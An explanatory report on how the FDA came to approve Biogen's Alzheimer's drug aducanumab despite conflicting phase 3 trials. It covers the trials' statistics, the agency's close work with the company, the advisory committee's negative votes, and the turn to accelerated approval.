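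Small bleeds often accompanied the swelling. In the EMERGE high-dose group, Budd Haeberlein and colleagues found microhaemorrhages (tiny bleeds within the brain) in 20% of patients with swelling and 9% of patients without it. The figures in ENGAGE were 19% and 6%. Bleeding on the brain's surface was also more common in patients with swelling.

Most patients with ARIA had no symptoms. Among high-dose patients with ARIA, 20% in EMERGE and 29% in ENGAGE reported symptoms, most often headache and sometimes confusion or dizziness. Serious events, including seizures, affected about 1.5% of all high-dose patients and 0.2% of those on placebo. Nearly all the swelling resolved during the trials. Sixteen patients died, eight on the high dose, three on the low dose and five on placebo. The investigators attributed none of the deaths to treatment.

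ARIA also raised doubts about the blinding. Patients with swelling had extra scans and sometimes had to pause their infusions, so they and their relatives could guess that the patient was on the drug. Biogen withheld the scan results from the clinicians who scored the CDR-SB, but the score still depends on what patients and relatives say in the interview. When Biogen's researchers removed every score recorded after a patient developed ARIA, the results barely changed. ARIA was also about equally common in both trials, so guessing can't easily explain why only EMERGE succeeded.

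### Biogen's explanation of the conflict

After the trials, Biogen investigated why the high dose had failed in ENGAGE, partly jointly with FDA. In *Investigating Partially Discordant Results in Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab* (2023), Mallinckrodt, Tian and colleagues, most of whom had worked at Biogen, found no explanation in ARIA or in patients' baseline characteristics. They instead pointed to a change of dose during the trials and to a few patients who declined very fast.

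In March 2017, Biogen raised the target dose for ApoE ε4 carriers in the high-dose group from 6 to 10 mg/kg, because later results from PRIME suggested that carriers could tolerate 10 mg/kg if the dose rose gradually. ENGAGE had enrolled about 200 more patients than EMERGE by then, so more of its patients had started on the old regimen. Among high-dose patients, 29% in EMERGE and 22% in ENGAGE received all 14 possible infusions of 10 mg/kg.

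The fast decliners were the roughly 1% of patients who worsened by more than 8 points in 78 weeks. Nine were in ENGAGE's high-dose group, more than in any other group in the two trials. Mallinckrodt and colleagues calculate that one such patient cancels the average benefit of about 20 others.

When the researchers left out the first 800 patients in each trial, most of whom had started before the dose change, the two trials had similar results. High-dose patients declined 29% less than placebo patients in ENGAGE and 24% less in EMERGE. But eight of ENGAGE's nine fast decliners were also among its first 800 patients. Leaving those patients out removes both the lower doses and most of the fast decliners, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

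A rough calculation suggests that the fast decliners explain only part of the conflict. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that 288 high-dose patients completed ENGAGE. Nine patients who each worsened by about 8 points more than average would shift that group's average by 0.25 points, less than the 0.42-point gap between the two trials. The other groups also had some fast decliners.

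The dose explanation also has problems. High-dose patients in ENGAGE received more of the drug than the trial's low-dose patients, yet they did slightly worse on the CDR-SB. Mallinckrodt and colleagues observe that if these patients had just received too little, their result should have fallen between the low-dose results and EMERGE's high-dose result. In EMERGE, where the fast decliners were evenly spread, leaving out the first 800 patients raised the slowing of decline only from 22% to 24%. The researchers accept that this increase may be a better guide to what the higher dose contributed.

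### Massie's reply, and the trouble with post hoc explanations

Tristan Massie, the FDA statistician who reviewed the application, told the panel that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another trial, according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. On his last slide, he described the evidence as coming "at best" from EMERGE only, as quoted in Pharmacy Times' *FDA Committee Does Not Recommend Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*.

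Massie also questioned EMERGE itself. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* reports his argument that its placebo group may have done unusually badly, making the drug look better than it was. If chance had made that group worsen by an extra 0.2 points, that would account for about half of the 0.39-point benefit. Peter Stein of FDA's Office of New Drugs disputed Massie's argument. Biogen's planning figures also weaken it somewhat, because the company had expected placebo patients to worsen by 2 points and they worsened by only 1.74.

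Biogen replied that chance was very unlikely to have produced a benefit on all four scales in EMERGE. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues add that 79 of 80 comparisons within subgroups, such as men and women or older and younger patients, favoured the drug. But every scale and every subgroup drew on the same patients. If the placebo group happened to include more people who were going to decline quickly, it would probably do worse on all four scales and in most subgroups. Agreement within one trial is therefore good evidence against a fluke on a single scale, but much weaker evidence against this kind of imbalance.

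Biogen's account of ENGAGE was a post hoc analysis, meaning that the researchers chose it after seeing the data. Such analyses are weak evidence because any two trials differ in many ways, and a determined search will usually find a difference that seems to explain their results. If a drug does nothing and analysts examine 20 independent subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a misleading result, the chance of at least one misleading result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Mallinckrodt's team tried to limit this problem by writing down hypotheses and methods, where possible, before running the analyses, but by then they already knew which trial had failed and when the dose had changed.

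The search was also one-sided, since Biogen mostly looked for what had gone wrong in ENGAGE. An equally thorough search for signs of luck in EMERGE might have found reasons to doubt its success.

Post hoc explanations can still be correct. The patients who joined after the dose change were randomly assigned to the drug or placebo, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing patients who happened to tolerate many infusions with patients who did not. The dosing explanation also predicts that patients who get the full dose from the start will benefit, which Biogen could have tested in a new trial. Mallinckrodt and colleagues call their account a partial explanation that does not replace the planned result, in which ENGAGE showed no effect.

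### Combining the two trials

Another approach is to combine the high-dose results without deciding which trial to believe. The usual method weights each trial by one divided by its squared standard error, so the more precise trial counts for more. A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing the width of each published interval by 3.92 gives that trial's standard error.

| | Difference from placebo (CDR-SB) | Standard error | Weight |
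|---|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | −0.39 | 0.60 ÷ 3.92 = 0.153 | 43 |
| ENGAGE | +0.03 | 0.59 ÷ 3.92 = 0.151 | 44 |

The pooled estimate is (43 × −0.39 + 44 × 0.03) ÷ 87 = −0.18 points, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √87 = 0.107. The 95% interval runs from −0.39 to +0.03, and the p-value is about 0.10. The best single estimate from both trials is therefore a benefit a little under half the size of EMERGE's, or roughly 10% less decline than on placebo.

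The interval includes zero benefit and barely includes a benefit as large as EMERGE's. It excludes the half-point benefit that Biogen had designed the trials to detect. By the usual standard, the two trials together don't show whether the high dose slows decline on the primary endpoint. Pooled results on other scales were more favorable. Mallinckrodt and colleagues combined the patients from both trials and found 19% less decline on ADAS-Cog13 and 30% less on everyday activities. Both results were nominally significant, meaning that the p-values were not adjusted for the number of tests.

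The calculation also assumes that the drug had the same true effect in both trials, which is part of what Biogen disputed. If it did, a gap of 0.42 points or more between the trials would arise by chance about one time in 20, which is suggestive but not decisive evidence that the true effects differed. A method that lets the true effect differ between trials gives the same estimate with a much wider interval, from about −0.59 to +0.23. Two trials are too few to tell how much the effect varies.

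Pooling cannot show how patients would have done if they had all received the full dose from the start. A later trial of a similar antibody, lecanemab, found a difference of −0.45 points, according to *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*. This makes a benefit of EMERGE's size at least plausible for this type of drug. But the panel did not have that result in November 2020, and success with another antibody would not have shown that aducanumab works.

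## What was the panel told, and how did it vote?

By the time the panel met on 6 November 2020, FDA's neurology reviewers had worked with Biogen for more than a year on an explanation of the two trials. Members read that explanation in a briefing document that the agency and the company had written together. FDA's statisticians disagreed with it, and their review was in an appendix near the back. The panel still sided with the statisticians, and no member voted to accept EMERGE as primary evidence that aducanumab works.

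### The working group

In May 2019, two months after Biogen stopped the trials, its head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed some of the results with Billy Dunn at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn ran FDA's neurology division and later its Office of Neuroscience. He suggested a formal meeting. Most of what the public knows about the following months comes from Congress. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the staffs of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce describe an 18-month investigation, in which they held briefings with FDA and reviewed more than 500,000 pages from the agency and the company. (Aduhelm is aducanumab's brand name.)

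At the formal meeting on 14 June, FDA's neurologists set out five conclusions that the data might support. The first two were that the drug did not work and that Biogen needed to run another trial. The third and fourth were that EMERGE proved the drug works, with ENGAGE either supporting that result or failing for reasons clear enough to set it aside. In both cases, FDA could grant ordinary approval. The fifth was that the drug qualified for accelerated approval because it removed plaque. To choose among these conclusions, FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

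The record of the group's first full meeting, on 2 July, is in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a set of documents that the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce released with the report. A small leadership team from both sides, including FDA's statistician Tristan Massie, was to talk twice a week. The group's first task was to "virtually complete" the trials by using models and simulations to estimate what they would have shown if they had run to the end. The record includes a reminder to maintain "scientific rigor and equipoise", or openness to either answer. It also says that participants should feel proud "to be driving this endeavor forward", which is hard to reconcile with equipoise.

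House staff asked FDA and Biogen each for a list of their contacts with the other and merged the two. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive emails in the year from July 2019, though their breakdown adds up to 118: 45 group meetings with Dunn and Samantha Budd Haeberlein, who ran clinical development at Biogen, seven without them, and 66 other calls and emails. Nobody knows the true total, because neither side wrote an official record of the 66 calls and emails, and FDA did not archive all the minutes of the group's meetings, which Biogen kept and emailed to it.

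A high number of contacts is weak evidence of bias. FDA encourages reviewers to advise sponsors while a drug is in development, and two identical trials with opposite results gave FDA and Biogen a lot to discuss. The missing records are a bigger problem, because without them outsiders can't check whether FDA's reviewers were testing Biogen's explanation of ENGAGE or helping to develop it.

### How the statisticians dropped out

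Massie's division took part in the first stage of the group's work, which examined whether stopping early had made the data unusable. Around October 2019, the group turned to why ENGAGE had failed, and the statisticians mostly stopped taking part. According to Massie, the neurology division said it no longer needed them and stopped inviting them. That division's clinical reviewer recalled that the statisticians had not engaged with this kind of exploratory analysis and were possibly uncomfortable with it. Both accounts could be true. Massie had suggested one of the methods, propensity score matching, which compares treated patients with similar patients on placebo, but the neurologists settled the final details without his team.

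The two divisions had already reached different conclusions. In September 2019, Massie told an internal meeting of FDA statisticians that the data did not amount to substantial evidence of effectiveness. The neurology team did not attend. A month later, nine months before Biogen completed its application, FDA told the company that ordinary approval looked like the most appropriate path.

Biogen applied in July 2020, and FDA aimed to decide by December, about three months before its deadline. The statisticians recalled Dunn telling them to concentrate on EMERGE and that they did not have to review ENGAGE. They reviewed it anyway, because their director thought their job was to judge all the evidence. FDA later asked the panel to leave ENGAGE aside too, in the first voting question.

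### One briefing document with two authors

This panel had received the usual separate briefing documents from the sponsor and FDA as recently as April 2018. For aducanumab, it got a joint document in which FDA's responses followed Biogen's sections.

FDA's cancer office had introduced joint documents in 2019, after consulting its panel, to avoid repeating the same facts, and it later received good feedback on them. FDA had used the format nine times before the aducanumab meeting, always for cancer drugs and, according to the House committees, where there was broad consensus. In such cases, a single document saves time and leaves out little disagreement. The cancer office's staff said they would hesitate to use one when FDA's reviewers disagreed among themselves.

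Biogen could read drafts of FDA's responses while it was still writing the sections that FDA was responding to. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff also asked the company to move a paragraph that FDA had drafted for its own response into the preceding Biogen section, and the final version includes this change. A panel member would have taken the paragraph for Biogen's argument and the text below it for FDA's independent reaction, although FDA had drafted both. One paragraph in a document of more than 300 pages probably changed nobody's vote, but members could not rely on the headings to know whose view they were reading.

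In the document, FDA and Biogen cited the dose change and the fast decliners to argue that ENGAGE did not cancel out EMERGE's result, as Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* describes. The statisticians wrote no part of this argument. They learned of the joint document only when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due and at least a month after the others had started writing. The neurology division made several changes in response to their comments.

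Massie also supplied a separate review about ten days before the package was due. Dunn did not think it was completely accurate, but he said the leaders of the statistics division insisted on including it. The review began on page 246, and the table of contents listed it only as "Appendix 2". The neurology division's clinical review was likewise labeled "Appendix 1", but the main text already made the neurologists' case, and members had to turn to the last appendix for the statisticians' full case.

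FDA released the document on 4 November, two days before the meeting. Biogen's shares rose 44%, according to Citeline's *Outlook For Biogen's Aducanumab Brightens Based On FDA Clues*, so investors evidently took the document as a sign that FDA wanted to approve the drug. The joint format also let Biogen present its position as FDA's. Even after the panel's vote, Biogen stated in a presentation that it "and the FDA" had concluded that ENGAGE did not meaningfully weaken its case. The statement did not indicate that FDA's statisticians disagreed.

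### FDA's review of its own conduct

A month after the meeting, Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen's BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) accused the agency of "unbridled enthusiasm" for a drug whose data did not justify it. (A BLA, or biologics license application, is what companies submit for antibodies.) The group asked for an investigation and wrote again in January. FDA's Office of Medical Policy then examined the agency's dealings with Biogen, using meeting records and interviews with six staff members. It finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before FDA approved the drug. The House committees made the findings public a year and a half later.

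The office found that the contacts had "exceeded the norm in some respects" but were appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment and the evidence was so unusual. It called the joint briefing document "not an appropriate approach in this instance" because FDA had no unified view to put in it. It recommended that FDA use joint documents only when its reviewers agree.

The office also criticised how FDA had handled the dispute between its divisions. Under agency policy, staff should take such a disagreement up the management chain, if necessary to the head of FDA's drug centre. This one went no higher than Dunn and the head of the statistics division. The director of the Office of New Drugs heard about it only around the time the panel's papers were due. Dunn remembered a meeting with the statistics division's leaders to discuss Massie's review, but the division's director did not.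 Both sides said that by then, postponing the panel to settle their differences would have made a December decision very difficult.

FDA's criticism of the joint document is more convincing than its finding that the contacts were appropriate, because it had a strong incentive to avoid criticizing the document. In reviewing the contacts, FDA judged itself by policies that encourage contact with sponsors, and it relied on records it admitted were incomplete. It also defended the collaboration partly by citing Dunn's early impression that EMERGE might be "a home run". House staff objected that FDA had agreed to work with Biogen before anyone had done the analyses needed to support that impression.

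FDA told the committees in August 2022 that it was still putting the recommendations into practice.

### The meeting of 6 November 2020

The panel met online for seven hours. Eleven people could vote, including four temporary members whom FDA had added for their expertise in neurology, biostatistics and patient advocacy, according to Citeline's *Aducanumab's Big Day Arrives*. Nathan Fountain, a professor of neurology, chaired the meeting. David Knopman, a site investigator in the trials according to Drug Discovery and Development, was absent because he had recused himself.

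Dunn opened FDA's presentation with a strong case for approval. Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020) contrasts his neurologists' broadly positive findings with the statistical review, which identified "flaws and inconsistencies" in the results. Advocacy groups and patient associations also spoke at the public hearing.

Accounts differ on how fully Massie's analysis was presented to the panel. Alzheimer Europe lists his results among the day's presentations, and FDA's internal review found that the statisticians had recorded a presentation in advance. But Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the panel, complained that the statistician who had done the careful analysis had not presented it. Perhaps members could watch Massie's recording beforehand, and the neurologists had most of FDA's time at the meeting.

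FDA made Massie's dissent harder to find by putting it in an appendix, but his arguments still reached the panel. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* recounts that members repeatedly referred to his review in their questions and comments. At least three thanked him by name in their closing remarks. It probably helped that the panel had its own biostatistician, who could follow a technical review and explain why it mattered.

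Emerson called FDA's presentation "terrifically one-sided" and objected that it mostly repeated the sponsor's conclusions, according to RAPS. Other members said they had struggled to separate the agency's view from the company's in the joint document. In Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*, members also accuse FDA of playing down the conflict between the trials. Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist who voted no, warned that approving a drug on weak data could delay better treatments for later patients, Medical Xpress (2020) reported.

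The online format may have made the discussion harsher. A commentary in Pink Sheet argues that members would hardly have been so harsh with FDA's team at the same table. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, thought that fewer people speak at virtual meetings. If so, a few forceful critics could have influenced their colleagues more than usual. That might explain some of the hostility, but it is a weak explanation for a vote in which no member supported the drug.

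### The four votes

The panel voted on four questions. Members could answer yes, no or "uncertain", an option that RAPS describes as novel. The table gives the results, with the questions shortened from FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020).

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed without ENGAGE, does EMERGE provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, the phase 1 trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
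| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of Alzheimer's disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all of this and the exploratory analyses, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

FDA began the question sheet with a summary of the law. It restated the usual two-trial standard, then described the kind of single large trial that can be enough. Such a trial would typically show consistent effects on several endpoints chosen in advance, and brain imaging might add support. Biogen claimed these same strengths for EMERGE, so before members reached the first question, they had read a description of sufficient evidence that favoured Biogen's case.

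The order of the questions then favored the drug. Members first considered EMERGE "without regard for Study 301" (FDA's name for ENGAGE), then PRIME and the biological effects. ENGAGE came up only at the end, before the final vote. Even then, FDA framed the issue as whether the failed trial "precludes" considering EMERGE independently, which made EMERGE's success the default and put the burden of proof on critics.

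The final question was also loaded. FDA asked members to answer in light of "the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", although the neurologists and statisticians disagreed about whether those analyses had provided any. FDA also cited evidence of an effect on the disease's biology as if the panel had accepted it, when only five of the 11 members had just called that evidence strong. Anyone who had voted yes on the first three questions would have found it awkward not to vote yes again on the fourth.

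Even the non-voting industry representative, Michael Gold, who worked for the drug company AbbVie, objected. He asked how FDA could "divorce the two studies from each other" when they had the same design and the same rules for admitting patients.

There is a reasonable case for considering EMERGE by itself first. If it was unconvincing even without the negative results from ENGAGE, its sister trial, there would be little point in arguing about why ENGAGE had failed. Considering EMERGE alone also makes the eight no votes on the first question more damaging, because those members rejected the trial on the terms most favourable to it.

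The order of the questions worked against the drug once the panel had rejected EMERGE by itself. Aaron Kesselheim, a physician and lawyer at Harvard, said it was hard for him to see PRIME as supporting evidence when EMERGE had not convinced him. The no votes rose from eight on the first question to ten on the last, so at least two of the three members who had not rejected EMERGE by itself voted no on the final question. FDA had offered PRIME, the biological effects and the exploratory analyses as reasons to rely on EMERGE, but no member voted yes on the final question.

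The joint document's effect on the vote is harder to judge. It leaned towards approval but failed to persuade the panel, which voted the other way. It may even have reduced support for the drug by making members suspicious of FDA's judgement. With separate documents, the vote might have been much the same, though the meeting might have been less bitter.

### What FDA did not ask

FDA did not ask the panel in any of the four questions whether aducanumab met the legal standard of substantial evidence, whether its benefits outweighed the risk of brain swelling and bleeding, or whether FDA should approve it. Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* reported that none of the 11 members considered the evidence sufficient for approval. This goes only slightly beyond the votes. FDA had told the panel that EMERGE supplied the primary evidence of effectiveness, so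 the panel's refusal to treat it as primary evidence left almost no basis for ordinary approval.

The panel also did not vote on whether removing plaque was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, the one scientific judgement that accelerated approval would require. The third question came closest, but a member could be sure that the drug cleared plaque and still doubt that this would help anyone. The House committees found that FDA never put accelerated approval to the panel for discussion or a vote, even though the agency's neurologists had listed it as an option in June 2019. Citeline's *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question* reports that one panel member later said FDA had "expressly disavowed" this route during the meeting. FDA turned to accelerated approval the April after the meeting.

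## Why did FDA approve the drug anyway?

In April 2021, five months after the panel's vote, most members of a senior council inside FDA also concluded that Biogen had not proved that aducanumab helps patients. That left FDA with little basis for ordinary approval. Within three weeks, its leaders turned to accelerated approval, arguing that the drug removes amyloid plaque and that removing plaque was reasonably likely to slow the disease. They did not ask the panel to review this new argument.

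### The council meetings of 31 March and 7 April

Biogen completed its application on 7 July 2020. For the next nine months, FDA considered the drug for ordinary approval. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce found no sign that the agency seriously considered accelerated approval in that time. The panel's vote did not end the dispute between FDA's neurologists and statisticians, so FDA took the application to its Medical Policy and Program Review Council, whose senior officials advise the agency's drug centre on complex decisions.

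The House committees later released the council's minutes. Kevin Krudys, the neurology division's clinical reviewer, argued that EMERGE was convincing and that ENGAGE did not contradict it. FDA's clinical pharmacologists, who study how a drug's effects vary with dose, supported him with simulations. They concluded that a useless drug was extremely unlikely to produce results as good as aducanumab's across all its doses and endpoints.

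The statisticians replied that the simulations had changed the definition of a false positive after the results were known. Adding endpoints can make a coincidence look rarer without adding any evidence. For example, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a false positive on one endpoint. If analysts also require a second, unrelated endpoint to favour the drug even slightly, the chance falls to 1.25%, because a useless drug passes that test half the time.

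They also had a good argument against Biogen's dose explanation. Patients without the gene variant ApoE ε4 had a 10 mg/kg target from the start, so they generally received more of the drug than carriers did. If low doses had caused ENGAGE's failure, non-carriers should have done better than carriers, but they generally did worse in both trials.

The council agreed that EMERGE was positive and ENGAGE negative. One member thought the evidence met the legal standard, but most did not, and most recommended a third trial. Another member argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, because millions of people might take it and risk brain swelling for no benefit.

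One senior leader, unnamed in the minutes, suggested accelerated approval, which had given cancer patients early access to drugs while trials continued. The council did not discuss the idea further because nobody had presented it as an option.

### Three weeks in April

After the second council meeting, the Office of New Drugs began to discuss accelerated approval seriously. Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of FDA's drug centre, asked for a briefing at which she could decide. At that briefing, on 26 April, the Office of Neuroscience and the Office of New Drugs recommended accelerated approval. Cavazzoni agreed, as did Peter Marks, who ran FDA's centre for biologics, and Richard Pazdur, who ran its cancer centre.

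Sylva Collins, the director of the Office of Biostatistics, dissented. Her superior, Shahvree Buckman-Garner, said she understood the arguments on both sides. FDA told Biogen on 28 April that it was considering accelerated approval, and granted it on 7 June.

The table shows where the main participants stood by then, according to the decision memo from FDA (2021).

| Official or team | Position |
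|---|---|
| Kevin Krudys, clinical reviewer | Ordinary approval, with accelerated approval also justified |
| Clinical pharmacology reviewers | Ordinary approval |
| Tristan Massie, statistical reviewer | No approval |
| Sylva Collins, Office of Biostatistics | No approval of any kind |
| Billy Dunn, Office of Neuroscience | Accelerated approval |
| Peter Stein, Office of New Drugs | Accelerated approval |
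| Patrizia Cavazzoni, drug centre | Accelerated approval |

Dunn's office had changed its position the most. In 2019 it had told Biogen that ordinary approval looked most appropriate, but in the memo it conceded that ENGAGE left too much doubt about the benefit to patients. Stein agreed, writing that the data were "not sufficiently compelling or persuasive" for ordinary approval (quoted in BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA's decision to approve Biogen's Aduhelm*, 2021).

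FDA published its memos on 22 June. Steenhuysen (2021) wrote in *FDA documents show struggle over approval of new Alzheimer's drug from Biogen* that they revealed "a clear struggle within the agency". In a letter reported by The Hospitalist, Cavazzoni wrote that dissent was to be expected and that "every opinion was heard".

Critics suspected that FDA's leaders had wanted to approve the drug and looked for another way once the first had failed. A commenter on Rogers's Alzforum report called the approval "face-saving". The timing fits this suspicion, since FDA changed the basis for approval within weeks after its own council rejected the previous one. Officials gave a different account in Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm's 'Complex' Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval*. They said that they had considered accelerated approval in response to the panel's vote,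 that it was not a "default", and that it "fit like a glove".

Some evidence supports the officials' account. FDA's neurologists had listed accelerated approval as a possibility in June 2019, and Marks and Pazdur, who had no known part in the collaboration with Biogen, both backed it. But neither specialized in Alzheimer's disease, and they heard the proposal at a meeting from which the drug's supporters had requested a decision. The council spent two sessions on the evidence but never assessed whether plaque could predict a benefit.

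### FDA's case for relying on plaque

Nobody in the dispute denied that aducanumab removes plaque, or that it removes more at higher doses and with longer treatment. FDA then had to decide whether removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients.

FDA first cited biological evidence for the amyloid hypothesis, pointing to inherited mutations that affect amyloid and cause Alzheimer's disease. Aducanumab had also lowered markers of tau and of nerve cell damage.

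For its main statistical argument, the agency compared whole treatment groups. Across EMERGE, ENGAGE and PRIME, the groups that lost more plaque generally declined less relative to placebo, except for the high-dose group in ENGAGE. The pharmacologists found a similar pattern in six other antibody programmes, where antibodies that removed little or no plaque had failed to slow decline and those that removed more had better results.

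Some of this evidence came out in the months after the panel met. Eli Lilly announced encouraging phase 2 results for donanemab, another antibody that targets plaque, in January 2021 and published them in March.

FDA also anticipated the complaint that it was rescuing a failed drug. It acknowledged that companies often seek approval based on a biological marker after a trial fails to show a benefit, and that this is usually inappropriate. It considered aducanumab different because EMERGE and PRIME had found slower decline as well as less plaque.

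FDA's final argument was that waiting for another trial would harm patients. *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease* (Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni, 2021) called aducanumab the first new drug for the disease in two decades. Existing drugs had modest effects on symptoms, and nobody knew whether they slowed the disease. A third trial would take years, by which time many people with early Alzheimer's would be too ill to benefit from its result. The law on accelerated approval requires FDA to consider how serious a disease is and whether patients have alternatives, so the harm of waiting was a legitimate consideration.

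### How well the evidence on plaque holds up

Massie objected that when he compared individual patients in EMERGE, he found little or no correlation between how much plaque they lost and how much they declined. The pharmacologists replied that such comparisons can mislead. The trials had randomly assigned patients to a dose, not to an amount of plaque removal, so patients who lost a lot of plaque might differ from the rest in other ways. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem.

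That reply is reasonable, but FDA did not apply it consistently. One reason the agency gave for relying on plaque was early results from a follow-up study in which it divided EMERGE's high-dose patients by how much plaque they had left. Those with little plaque had declined less. This comparison between individual patients has the same weakness that the pharmacologists had found in Massie's.

The comparison of groups was also weak, because there were few of them and the exception was one of the two largest high-dose groups. The statisticians argued that the overall pattern depended heavily on PRIME, which was much smaller and shorter than the phase 3 trials. FDA still called the ENGAGE result "aberrant".

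FDA had taken the opposite view of plaque three years earlier. In guidance to companies in February 2018, it said there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on markers like plaque would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Accelerated approval requires almost exactly that likelihood. The guidance was still in force in December 2022, according to the House committees.

Guidance does not bind FDA, and an agency should be able to change its mind when evidence improves. Results for lecanemab and donanemab had appeared since the guidance came out. Later trials partly supported FDA's prediction. Lecanemab succeeded in phase 3, but Roche reported in November 2022 that another antibody, gantenerumab, had failed in two trials. Removing plaque may well help some patients, but in June 2021 the evidence was still weak enough to need outside scrutiny.

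### Had the panel answered a different question?

On the day of the approval, Dunn wrote to Nathan Fountain, the panel's chair, that the panel had considered evidence of clinical benefit and that accelerated approval was "not directly discussed" at the meeting (*Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, 2021). On this view, FDA accepted the panel's advice that EMERGE could not support ordinary approval, then decided a question the panel had never considered.

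This is true of the votes but less so of the discussion. According to Krudys's summary of the meeting, which FDA quoted in its decision memo, members mostly accepted the effect on plaque but doubted that it was related to how patients fared. FDA's new argument also relied partly on EMERGE and PRIME as signs of benefit, though the panel had found both trials unpersuasive.

Members had little reason to examine amyloid's use as a surrogate more closely, because Dunn had told them that FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", as RAPS reported. If the panel had answered a different question, FDA had good reason to ask it the new one, though the law did not require this. FDA had 40 days between telling Biogen about the switch and approving the drug, and it needs to give only 15 days' notice of a panel meeting. A short online meeting would have been difficult to arrange but probably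 possible.

Another meeting might not have changed the decision. FDA's leaders had already heard a detailed case against approval from Collins and Massie and rejected it. But the panel could have questioned those leaders in public about the 2018 guidance and ENGAGE's high-dose group before patients started taking the drug. Scott Emerson, the panel's biostatistician, later stressed in *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (2022) that FDA had gone against both its Office of Biostatistics and the panel.

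### Eight years to confirm the benefit

FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial and until February 2030 to submit its report. That allowed just over eight years for the trial, whereas EMERGE and ENGAGE together had taken about three and a half.

Some extra time was reasonable. A company must design a trial and find sites before it can recruit anyone, and patients may be reluctant to risk a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. Citeline's *Aducanumab Accelerated Approval Reflects US FDA Flexibility* raised doubts on the day of approval about whether the trial was feasible. But the difficulty of recruiting patients after approval is also a reason to run the trial first, as most of the council had recommended. Accelerated approval gave Biogen less reason to hurry, since it could sell the drug in the meantime and a negative result could lead FDA to withdraw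 the approval.

The long deadline also weakens FDA's argument that accelerated approval dealt with the remaining uncertainty. Someone with early Alzheimer's in 2021 could have taken the drug for years and died before learning whether it worked.

### A label for everyone with Alzheimer's disease

FDA first approved aducanumab "for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease", with no limit on the stage of illness. The phase 3 trials had included only people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The label also did not restrict the drug to patients with confirmed plaque, even though FDA had approved it because it removed plaque.

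The label's wide scope was largely FDA's idea. In June 2020, before Biogen had completed its application, the agency told the company that a reasonable draft label would cover patients with Alzheimer's disease generally. Biogen's draft later described the drug as delaying clinical decline, and in May 2021 FDA replaced this with "treatment of Alzheimer's disease". The new wording dropped the claim about clinical decline, which FDA no longer thought Biogen had proved, but still covered everyone with the disease.

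The House committees found that Biogen's own staff had worried about such a label. The staff warned that the company could lose credibility by promoting the drug to people unlike those in its trials, and that nobody knew how safe the drug was for those people. Biogen nevertheless had "NO plan to push back".

The two main reasons FDA gave were that the drug would probably bind to amyloid at any stage of the disease, and that a narrow label might exclude patients who started treatment early and then got worse. But even if the drug binds to amyloid in someone with advanced dementia, removing the amyloid may not help them. FDA's safety reviewer, Natalie Branagan, had also warned that the trials might underestimate the harm from side effects in a wider population, because the trial patients were younger than most people with Alzheimer's.

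In July 2021, a month after the approval, FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request, following criticism from experts and confusion among doctors. The new text said treatment should begin in patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia, as in the trials. FDA could have used that wording from the beginning. It restricted when patients could start but not how long they could continue, so it also addressed FDA's concern about people whose disease progressed.

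### Patient groups and Biogen's money

*FDA approves Biogen's controversial Alzheimer's drug in historic decision* (Mukherjee, 2021) reported that patient groups had pressed for approval. The Alzheimer's Association, the largest Alzheimer's charity in the United States, and UsAgainstAlzheimer's were among the most prominent. Both had received money from Biogen, although drug companies provided only a small share of the Alzheimer's Association's income. Biogen also planned to target patient groups in its marketing campaign and asked some of them for their views on the label.

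The funding makes the groups' support weaker evidence of what patients in general wanted, and patients themselves were divided. But it doesn't prove that Biogen bought that support. The groups represented people with a fatal disease and almost no treatments, so they would have had strong reasons to want the drug anyway.

FDA officials said that patients and caregivers had told them they were willing to accept uncertainty about the drug's benefit, and that this influenced the decision, according to BioCentury's *FDA cites patient, caregiver risk tolerance as factors in Alzheimer's approval* (2021). Patients are the best judges of how much risk they will take for a possible benefit. But their willingness to take it does not make the benefit more likely, and the panel and the statisticians doubted that the drug had one.

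### Three resignations

Joel Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis who had voted no, resigned from the panel on 7 June, the day of the approval. He objected that FDA had made the decision without further discussion with the panel.

David Knopman resigned next, on 9 June. He had been recused from the November meeting, but he was disappointed by how FDA had treated the panel's advice and did not want to be in that position again.

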